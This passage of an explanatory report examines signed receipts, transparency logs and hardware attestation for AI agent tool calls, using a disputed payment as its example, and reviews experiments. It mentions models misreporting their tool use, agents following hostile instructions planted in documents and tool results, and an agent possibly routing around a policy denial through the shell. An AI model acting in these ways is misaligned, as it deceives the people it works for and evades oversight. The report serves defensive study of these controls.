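3. The agent signs the canonical form of the record and sends the same text to the customer's software.
4. The customer's software signs it and returns the signature, or declines.

The customer's private key never leaves the customer's system. If the customer declines to sign, the agent can still publish the receipt with one signature. That receipt is valid under the format, but a reader should treat it as the contractor's claim alone.

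The customer's signature may not show that anyone checked the payment. By signing, the caller accepts that the record represents work it delegated, but the draft doesn't require the caller to recompute the hashes or check the result. Because the record contains only a hash of the payment request, software that signs automatically could approve a 9,000-euro payment that the customer never looked at, and the contractor could later use that signature to defend itself. Before signing, the customer's software should get the full request, check its amount and hash, and ask the payment service about the result.

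Two names on a receipt may also belong to one party. The draft allows the caller and the agent to have the same identifier, and even separate identifiers don't help if the contractor manages both keys. Two independent parties can still collude to sign a record of something that never happened, as xkumakichi acknowledges.

The draft suggests that payment systems require both signatures above a certain value and require an outside record for payment tools. But the field that marks a tool as a payment tool isn't signed, so somebody could delete it and avoid the stricter rule unless the verifier gets the tool's type from another trusted source.

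Someone who steals a party's signing key can forge that party's signature for as long as the key remains valid. Under XAIP, verifiers look up each party's current keys when they check a receipt. This stops them from accepting a key that its owner has withdrawn, whatever date the thief puts on the receipt. But genuine old receipts also fail the check if the key that signed them is no longer on the owner's current list.

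### A receipt from the payment service

In Sello, the service that receives the call signs the receipt. Sello must also deliver the receipt to the customer, who owns the agent, without relying on the contractor, who operates the agent and may want to hide the receipt. Figuera solves this by publishing the receipt encrypted so that only the owner can read it.

The encryption uses a key pair, like a signature, but in the other direction: anyone can encrypt with the public key, and only the holder of the private key can decrypt. The customer's public key travels inside the agent's authorization token, the signed text that the agent presents to show what it may do. For the disputed payment, Sello would work like this:

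1. The agent sends the payment request and its token to the payment service.
2. The service checks the signature of the party that issued the token, and takes the customer's public key from it.
3. The service makes the payment or refuses it.
4. It writes a record with the kind of action, hashes of the request and the reply, the result and the time.
5. It encrypts this record with the customer's public key.
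6. It signs the encrypted record with its own private key.
7. It publishes the result to a log whose checkpoints outside witnesses co-sign, and gets back a proof that the log contains it.

The receipt therefore has the form

receipt = Sign(service's key, Encrypt(customer's public key, record))

The contractor can't replace the customer's public key, because the issuer's signature on the token would no longer verify. This protects the customer only if the contractor doesn't control the issuer. A contractor who issues the token could put a different encryption key in it, and the customer couldn't read the receipts.

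The customer finds and checks the receipt without the contractor's involvement. The customer hashes the token and queries the log for every entry with that hash. For each entry, the customer's software checks that the log's address matches, verifies the log's proof, looks up the service's public key in a registry, checks the signature and decrypts the record.

The decrypted record contains a hash of the request but not the amount. If the contractor produces a request for 900 euros, the customer can hash it in canonical form and compare the result with the recorded hash. If the two differ, the service recorded a different request. A customer who knows every other detail of the payment can also insert 9,000 and check whether the hashes match. Services can add their own fields under the format, so a payment service could include the amount, which the encryption would keep private.

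Anyone who reads the log can still count the entries and see which service signed each one and which ones share a token. Anyone who has the token, including the contractor, can find the entries that share it but can't decrypt them.

### A stolen key and the log's clock

A thief with the payment service's key can backdate a false receipt, so Sello ignores the receipt's own date when it decides whether to trust a revoked key. It uses the time at which the log added the entry, which the thief can't choose:

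reject the receipt if the key is revoked and t_log ≥ t_revoked

Suppose a thief copies the key on 1 June and the service revokes it on 9 June. On 10 June, the thief publishes a false receipt dated 20 May. The customer rejects it because it entered the log after the revocation. A genuine receipt that entered the log on 20 May remains valid.

If the thief publishes the false receipt on 5 June, the rule accepts it. Figuera acknowledges this gap between the theft and the revocation. If the service knew when the theft happened, it could close the gap by dating the revocation to 1 June, but the customer would then also reject the genuine receipts from the following eight days. The customer's software may also miss a new revocation for up to 24 hours, because it can keep a copy of the registry for that long.

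A delay in publishing could cause the opposite error. Figuera recommends that services publish receipts in the background to avoid slowing the agent. A genuine receipt from just before the revocation might then reach the log just afterward, and the customer would reject it.

Routine key changes are simpler. The service starts using a new key with a new identifier, and the registry keeps the old key so that customers can still check earlier receipts. The registry is a file signed by one trusted operator, an arrangement Figuera regards as temporary. Whoever controlled that operator's key could presumably add a false key for the payment service.

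### What can still go wrong with Sello

Sello produces a receipt only when the agent calls a participating service. If the agent pays the translator through a bank that doesn't use Sello, the log stays empty, just as it would if the agent had paid nobody. Figuera suggests that selected services could publish a regular signal during each session, so that a missing signal would be noticeable. The contractor could block that traffic too, and Figuera hasn't built this extension.

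The payment service could also lie. If it had added the zero by mistake, it could sign a receipt for a request of 9,000 euros, alone or with the contractor's help. Figuera guards against this by comparing receipts from several independent services. That might work for a hotel booking that involves an airline, a hotel and a card company, but a single payment may have only one service that can sign.

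A dishonest service could also sign the same payment twice. The customer's software treats two receipts as one event if their service, token, action and hashes match and their times match to the second. This removes simple duplicates, but it could merge two real payments made in the same second unless their replies differ, for example in a transaction number.

Retrieval may be incomplete as well, because valid proofs don't show that the log returned every matching receipt. The log's operator may have left some out on purpose, the log's search index may not cover them, or the service may have published them to a different log. One remedy Figuera describes is for the log to sign a statement that its answer is complete up to a certain length. The customer could also download the whole log and search it, or have services publish to several independent logs. The first version of Sello does none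 of this. If the customer loses the private encryption key, nobody can read the old receipts.

The biggest obstacle is that no service used Sello when the paper appeared, and Figuera acknowledges that services had no reason to. They could gain one if a law required receipts, customers paid more for them, or payment networks refused to settle transactions without them. The payment networks are the most relevant here because they already have to confirm what each party did before money moves.

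Without Sello, the customer can still ask the payment service for its own record of the request. That record comes from the same independent source, but there is no public log to check it against, and the service could change it before answering.

### Hardware that vouches for software

Many disputes are about whether the contractor's check really ran, and a payment service can't help settle that. Attested hardware is meant to make the contractor's own machine a credible source of evidence.

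It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area where a processor runs a program with its memory encrypted and shielded from the rest of the machine, including the machine's administrator. The processor can also sign a report, called an attestation, that contains a hash of the software it loaded. Anyone can check the attestation against keys that the chip's manufacturer publishes.

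TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a format for records based on such reports. OPAQUE, which sells this kind of protected computing, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that it would provide neutral governance for the specification. It also said that a technical group at the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry body, would be in charge of the details. Infosecurity Magazine later reported that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mentions of the coalition.

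According to AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1* (2026), the project's own summary of the specification, a record can include:

- the hardware platform and the hash of the software it loaded
- the policy's hash, its version and the enforcement mode
- the model's name, version and a hash of its weights
- the sensitivity of the data
- the number of tool calls and a hash of their transcript
- how and from what source somebody built the software
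- the public key that verifies the record

Some of these fields deserve more trust than others. In the project's example, the record contains a hash of an Anthropic model's weights. A gateway on the contractor's machine can't measure a model that runs on the provider's servers, so somebody else would have to supply that model's hash.

AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026) describes a gateway that produces TRACE records. At startup, the gateway hashes its code, policy and settings, and ties the result to the hardware's report before it accepts any tool calls. It keeps its signing key inside the TEE. The agent sends each call to the gateway, which checks it against the policy and adds the decision to a hash-linked log. At the end of the session, the gateway signs a record that covers the log.

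The customer then checks the hardware report, the software's hash, the policy's hash and the signature. As in CATP, the policy comparison is optional and happens only if the customer supplies the approved hash to the verification command.

If all the checks pass, the contractor can't easily claim that a strict policy was in force when the gateway had loaded a lax one. This improves on an ordinary receipt, but it doesn't settle the dispute about the zero. Current records stop at the gateway, and according to *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026), the developers still have to extend attestation to the tool's server. Each entry gives the tool's name, the type of data and the decision, but not the arguments, so the customer would need a separate record of those to see whether the gateway had passed on a request for 900 or 9,000.

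Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use attestation to let a user verify that a guardrail, a program that enforces safety rules, ran before a response. This addresses the risk that developers falsely advertise a safety measure. They run the whole agent in a TEE together with an open-source guardrail, whereas cMCP attests only the gateway and leaves the agent outside.

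### Attested code and a poor policy

Suppose the contractor mistyped the limit as 10,000 euros. The gateway loads this policy, allows the 9,000-euro payment and signs an accurate record. The hardware report is genuine, and the hashes match. Attestation shows which rules the gateway loaded but not whether they are right, a limit that Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, states himself. *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* (Mboizi, 2026) likewise notes that a record doesn't prove a model's decisions correct, safe or lawful. Only somebody who reads the policy and knows the agreed limit will notice the extra zero.

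The code may also be faulty. If a gateway misread an amount, much as CATP's adapter merged two different commands, the TEE would protect the faulty code from tampering just as it would protect correct code.

A customer who sees the right policy hash also has to check the enforcement mode. cMCP has three modes, and only the default, "enforcing", blocks forbidden calls. "Advisory" records a denial but lets the call proceed, and "silent" evaluates the policy but neither logs nor blocks. The gateway can also run without special hardware. It still signs its records in that case, but AgenTrust acknowledges that they carry no hardware proof.

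The gateway renews its attestation when the policy changes, and by default a report counts as fresh for 24 hours. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the running gateway an hour after startup may not change the report. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* describes attestation at launch as established and continuous attestation during operation as largely undefined. By default, the gateway signs one TRACE record per session, so the customer may wait hours for evidence of a payment unless the contractor configures a record for each call.

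Stealing the keys is harder than with ordinary software, but possible. The TEE.fail attack extracted attestation keys from fully updated AMD and Intel systems with equipment that cost less than $1,000, though it required physical access to the machine. An attacker with such a key can sign a report for software that never ran, and the customer then depends on the chip's manufacturer to withdraw trust in the key.

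The machine's location therefore matters. If the contractor rents a protected machine from a large cloud company, the contractor probably can't attach equipment to its memory. If the machine is in the contractor's office, the contractor has physical access to it, and the hardware doesn't reliably stop an attacker with that access.

TRACE is also new, and its main supporters sell the hardware and services that it uses. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but a download count includes automatic installations and doesn't show how many organizations rely on the records. Siddique proposes keeping the format open while a commercial authority vouches for the evidence, but he concedes that this could again concentrate trust in a few companies.

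### Does the EU AI Act require signed logs?

Vendors often present signed receipts as a way to meet the EU AI Act. cMCP's documentation lists Article 12 among the requirements it covers. *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft from the vendor Asqav, ties signed, hash-linked receipts to Articles 12 and 26.

The articles require logs but not signatures. As adopted in 2024, Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. For remote biometric identification, the article lists what the logs must contain, such as the times of use and the people who verified a match, but the list doesn't include a signature or hash. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months,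 and Article 26 puts a similar duty on the organizations that use the systems.

An ordinary log could therefore satisfy these articles if it recorded the right events and somebody kept it long enough, and a log that left those events out could fail them even if it was a signed chain. The Act does not prescribe signatures, but they may still help a company convince a regulator that nobody altered the log, which is a sound reason to use them.

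The drafts support this reading. Gomes Marques's draft requires hash links, outside timestamps and a minimum storage period, all of which Farley's format either leaves optional or doesn't address. Of the three, only the storage period comes from specific legal articles, according to the draft's own comparison. Figuera, who would benefit from a legal requirement, writes that none existed in 2026.

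The Act's duties for high-risk systems also don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported that an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The duties still won't cover many agents after that, since paying invoices or updating documentation doesn't by itself make a system high-risk.

Some requirements in Gomes Marques's draft would be useful to a customer anyway. The signer must be an identifiable legal entity. The operator must keep the policy and the underlying data for as long as the receipt. If no policy check took place, the receipt must record an "observation" instead of "allow".

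The draft also shows why a claim of compliance needs to specify a version. It requires each receipt to hash only the signed content of the previous one, and it fills the first link with zeros. Both rules conflict with Farley's later August version, even though Gomes Marques describes the profile as compatible with Farley's format.

For now, the customer has to put most of these demands into the contract, which can name the signer, the registry for the signer's keys, the deadline for reporting a stolen key and the storage period. For payments, the contract can also give the customer direct access to the payment service's records, so the customer doesn't have to ask the contractor for them after money goes missing.

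## What do these controls cost, and what have experiments shown?

Zhou timed CATP on a Mac with an eight-core Intel processor to measure how much it slows an agent down. The test ran 200 pairs of checks on each of two runtimes, Claude Code and Codex, with a policy in place for one check in each pair. The check with a policy took a median of about 85 milliseconds longer on both runtimes.

That time covers both applying the policy and saving the record. Zhou didn't time the two separately, so the figures don't reveal how much of the delay comes from waiting for the disk. Over a run of 1,000 tool calls, the addition is

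1,000 × 0.085 s = 85 s

That is the delay a policy adds on a machine where CATP already runs. A contractor who had no hook before would see a longer delay, because the runtime starts CATP afresh for every call, which takes more than 140 milliseconds even if CATP finds no policy. The whole check takes about 230 milliseconds, or nearly four minutes over 1,000 calls. Zhou's timings don't include the hook that runs after a call.

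Whether four minutes matters depends on the job. In tests by Hu and colleagues, an agent without receipts took 19.4 seconds per task and made about 7.9 calls, or roughly 2.5 seconds per call. At that pace, 1,000 calls take about 41 minutes, and CATP would add about 9%. An agent that mostly reads small files would slow down more noticeably. Waiting for people can easily add more time than the software. If one call in a hundred needs a minute of someone's attention, the same run waits ten minutes.

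### Why the timings can't be ranked

*Notarized Agents* reports much smaller figures for Sello, the protocol in which the service receiving a call signs the receipt. The table lists them with the timings for other systems. The CATP and Sello figures are medians.

| Operation | Time | Machine | Not included |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATP checks a call and saves the record | 85 ms | Intel Mac | Starting the program |
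| CATP creates a receipt from the log | 184 ms | Intel Mac | Delivering the receipt |
| CATP verifies a receipt offline | 174 ms | Intel Mac | Obtaining the files and the key |
| Sello creates a receipt | 0.45 ms | Apple M2 laptop | Sending it to a log over the network |
| Sello verifies a receipt | 0.28 ms | Apple M2 laptop | Fetching it from the log |
| Hu and colleagues' system verifies a receipt | 0.47 ms | Not stated | Judging whether the source supports the claim |
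| Basu's system compares a response with its receipts | 12 ms | Not stated | Opening cited web pages |
| Zexun Wang's system, operation not specified | 0.35 ms | Not stated | Unclear |

The tests of Sello and CATP timed different work, so the almost 190-fold difference in their results is not a like-for-like comparison of speed. Figuera created the Sello receipts inside a program that was already running and had warmed up on 500 other receipts, with a simulated log in the same program. CATP starts a new program for each call and waits for the disk. Starting CATP alone takes about 300 times as long as creating a Sello receipt. Sello also makes no policy decision.

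The delays also affect different parties. The contractor's agent has to wait for CATP before it can act, while a payment service that uses Sello can answer the agent first and publish the receipt later. The service still has to compute the receipts, which would take nearly half of one processor core at 1,000 calls a second, based on Figuera's figures. A fair ranking would test each system with the same request on the same machine, and with the same guarantee that the record survives a crash.

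The verification times have a similar problem. Figuera estimates that a customer could check 100,000 Sello receipts in about 32 seconds. Running CATP's verification command 100,000 times would take nearly five hours, but the program would probably spend much of that time starting up. A verifier that kept running between receipts should be much faster.

### Storage and stronger proofs

Receipts take little space. A CATP receipt is 977 bytes, a Sello receipt is 467 bytes, and a receipt from Hu and colleagues' system is 1,876 bytes, so 1,000 of the largest fit in two megabytes.

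The supporting evidence can be much larger. The log export in Zhou's timing test was 978 bytes, but exports grow with the log over the day. If each entry took a kilobyte, the receipt for the day's thousandth call would need an export of about a megabyte. With Sello, someone also has to store the original requests and replies.

CATP took 0.17 seconds to prepare a checkpoint for a log of 1,000 entries and 1.14 seconds for a log of 50,000. The agent doesn't have to wait for this. Zhou didn't measure publishing time, which depends on the service that receives the checkpoint.

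Running the job again takes far longer than checking its records. Hu and colleagues' system rechecked a saved record in 1.3 milliseconds. Running the agent again and comparing the two histories took 16.9 seconds, about as long as the original task.

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation followed certain rules without revealing its private inputs. Basu cites a system that needs minutes per query to prove that a particular model produced an answer, and objects that a correctly computed answer may still be false. CATP's optional zero-knowledge proof takes about half a second to create and under a millisecond to verify. It is much faster because it covers only a narrow authorization rule, which is simpler than running a model or using CATP's own policy language.

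### Catching false reports about tool calls

Basu tested whether receipts can expose a model that misreports its tool use. The test set contained 1,800 made-up agent responses in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained a planted error, such as reporting a search that never happened, a wrong number of e-mails or a web page the agent never opened. Basu compared receipts with four other ways of finding the errors.

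| Method | Planted errors found | Correct responses flagged | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for suspicious patterns | 35% | 8% | 2 ms |
| Ask the model twice and compare | 45% | 12% | 3–5 s |
| Compare the wording with the tool's output | 52% | 18% | 1–2 s |
| Use a trained classifier | 68% | 10% | 50 ms |
| Use receipts | 91% | 4% | 12 ms |

Receipts did well partly because the planted errors were of a kind that receipts make easy to detect. Basu's receipts record how many results a tool returned, so a program can catch a changed count by comparing two numbers. A summary that gets every number right but distorts an e-mail's meaning is harder to catch. Basu acknowledges this and warns that real errors may be subtler than planted ones.

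The system also asks the model to label each claim with its source. Between 85% and 92% of responses complied, depending on the model. Without the labels, the system can still check counts, but it has trouble recognizing a guess that the model presents as a fact.

The published percentages are not fully consistent. The test set had equal numbers of six kinds of error, so the overall rate should equal the average of the six rates. That average is about 87%, but the average across the four languages is about 91%. Each kind had 200 examples, so a single count could give 94% or 94.5% for invented tool calls, but not the published 94.2%. The figures might be averages over several models or runs, but the preprint doesn't describe any such averaging.

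It also doesn't explain why the system missed about one in seventeen invented calls. Each of these responses cited an identifier that didn't exist, which a simple lookup should always catch.

Basu's test provides little evidence about the value of the signature, because none of the planted errors involved a forged or altered receipt. An unsigned record that the model couldn't edit would presumably have worked as well. The improvement came from keeping the tool's results in a form that a program could compare with the answer.

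### Do receipts help an agent do its job?

Hu and colleagues gave an agent 2,550 tasks and ran each one three times in every setup. The setups had the same model, instructions, tools and limits, but differed in their use of receipts, a stopping rule and a stricter claim check. The stopping rule let the agent stop searching once it had found a passage that seemed to support its claim. The stricter check rejected a claim if one of its numbers, names or dates was missing from the cited passage, or if the claim and the passage used opposite words such as "opened" and "closed".

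| Setup | Tasks completed | Unsupported claims accepted | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 71.4% | 28.8% | 7.9 |
| Receipts | 71.4% | 28.8% | 7.9 |
| Early stopping | 73.0% | 13.5% | 5.3 |
| Claim check | 71.9% | 9.1% | 7.9 |
| Early stopping and claim check | 72.5% | 7.6% | 5.4 |
| All three | 72.8% | 6.2% | 5.5 |

Receipts alone made no difference to the results, and 99.9% of the final answers were identical with and without them. This is good for a recording system, which shouldn't affect the agent's behavior, but it gives a contractor no reason to expect receipts to make the agent more accurate. The large drop in unsupported claims came from the other two rules. Adding receipts to both was followed by a small further drop, which the preprint doesn't explain. The differences in completed tasks were small, and the margins of error overlap for the setups where the preprint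 reports them.

In a separate test of how well the system detects altered records, Hu and colleagues made 1,280 substitutions in valid receipts, such as attaching a real receipt to a different claim or taking evidence from another run. The system detected 1,275 of them. Pairing an ordinary citation with a log under the same run number caught only 23% of the receipts moved to another claim, because the citation and the log were each still valid on their own. The system caught 99% of these receipts because it hashes the claim, the source and the history together.

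The preprint doesn't explain the five misses, although an exact comparison of hashes should catch every change it covers.

Checking for valid receipts did little to stop unsupported claims. On the 384 judged pairs mentioned earlier, a program that accepted every claim with a valid receipt accepted 180 of the 192 unsupported claims. The stricter claim check stopped most of these but also rejected 28 of the 192 supported claims.

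The preprint doesn't identify the model or the set of tasks. Its appendix gives a protocol for recording hardware and breaking down results by claim length and kind of tool action, but it includes no hardware details and no figures for those breakdowns.

### Removing one part at a time

Zexun Wang tested a system that decides, before an action runs, whether to allow it, simulate it first, require a person's approval or block it. The 96 test cases came from 24 starting cases, each replayed in four kinds of runtime. Wang compared the complete system with fixed rules and a simple risk score, then removed one part at a time.

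| Version | Decisions that matched the expected answer | Cases sent for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 96 of 96 | 28 |
| Without details of the destination and account | 84 | 16 |
| Without labels for how enforceable an approval is | 88 | 36 |
| Without hashes and related integrity data | 96 | 28 |
| Fixed rules | 56 | Not given |
| Simple risk score | 36 | Not given |

The same command can be harmless if it sends a file to the company's own server but dangerous if it sends the file to somebody's personal account. When Wang removed details of the destination, the system made 12 wrong decisions and sent 12 fewer cases for approval. But each starting case appears four times, so those 12 errors could come from just three cases.

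Removing the integrity data changed no decisions but made the hashes of the saved records unstable in all 96 cases. This supports treating the policy check and the record as separate controls, though the unstable hashes were expected, since a system can't keep a stable hash without integrity data.

Wang's company, Ond Holdings, maintains both the system and the test cases, which makes the perfect score weaker evidence. According to the preprint, the score means only that the system's decisions fit the categories the test was designed to exercise. The score also doesn't indicate how many approvals a contractor should expect. The complete system sent 29% of the cases to a person because 28 of the 96 expected answers were "require approval".

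### Did any of the tests stop real harm?

The contractor mainly wants to know whether these controls prevent forbidden changes when a model misbehaves. The studies mostly measured other things.

| Study | Altered records | False claims | Harmful calls | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | Selected cases | Not measured | Four scripted calls, all stopped | Not measured |
| Figuera | Argued but not tested | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
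| Basu | Not measured | 1,200 planted errors | Not measured | Not measured |
| Hu and colleagues | 1,280 substitutions | 384 judged pairs | Planted instructions, with no policy engine | 2,550 tasks |
| Zexun Wang | Stability of hashes | Not measured | Decisions on 96 replayed cases | Not measured |

Zhou's four denials worked on real runtimes, but the tool calls were scripted. The test therefore couldn't show whether a model would have responded to a denial by trying another route, such as the shell.

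Hu and colleagues tested how a model responds to hostile instructions planted in documents and tool results. The agent resisted 44% of these attacks without receipts or extra rules, 63% with only receipts for the final answer, and 91% with receipts, early stopping and the claim check. The improvement from receipts alone is hard to reconcile with the finding that they changed nothing on ordinary tasks, and Hu and colleagues don't explain the difference in their preprint. The tests measured whether the agent followed the planted instructions, and didn't include a separate policy engine that could block its calls.

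None of these five preprints reports a more direct experiment, which would give a model a shell and some planted instructions, let it choose its own calls, and count forbidden changes with and without the policy check. Such an experiment would also count the legitimate jobs that the check stopped, and deliberately break the check in some runs to see whether the system failed closed.

All five sets of results come from the people who built the systems. None includes a replication by another group or data from agents in everyday use. They differ in how easily an outsider could repeat them. Zhou supplies fixed versions of the software, the raw results and the scripts that produce the tables. Figuera identifies the exact version of the code and includes the timing program. Basu promises to release the software and test set, but the preprint omits their address for anonymous review. Hu and colleagues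 supply a complete two-event example, enough to test the verifier but not to recompute the main results. Zexun Wang's test is the hardest to repeat because neither the cases nor the exact thresholds are public.
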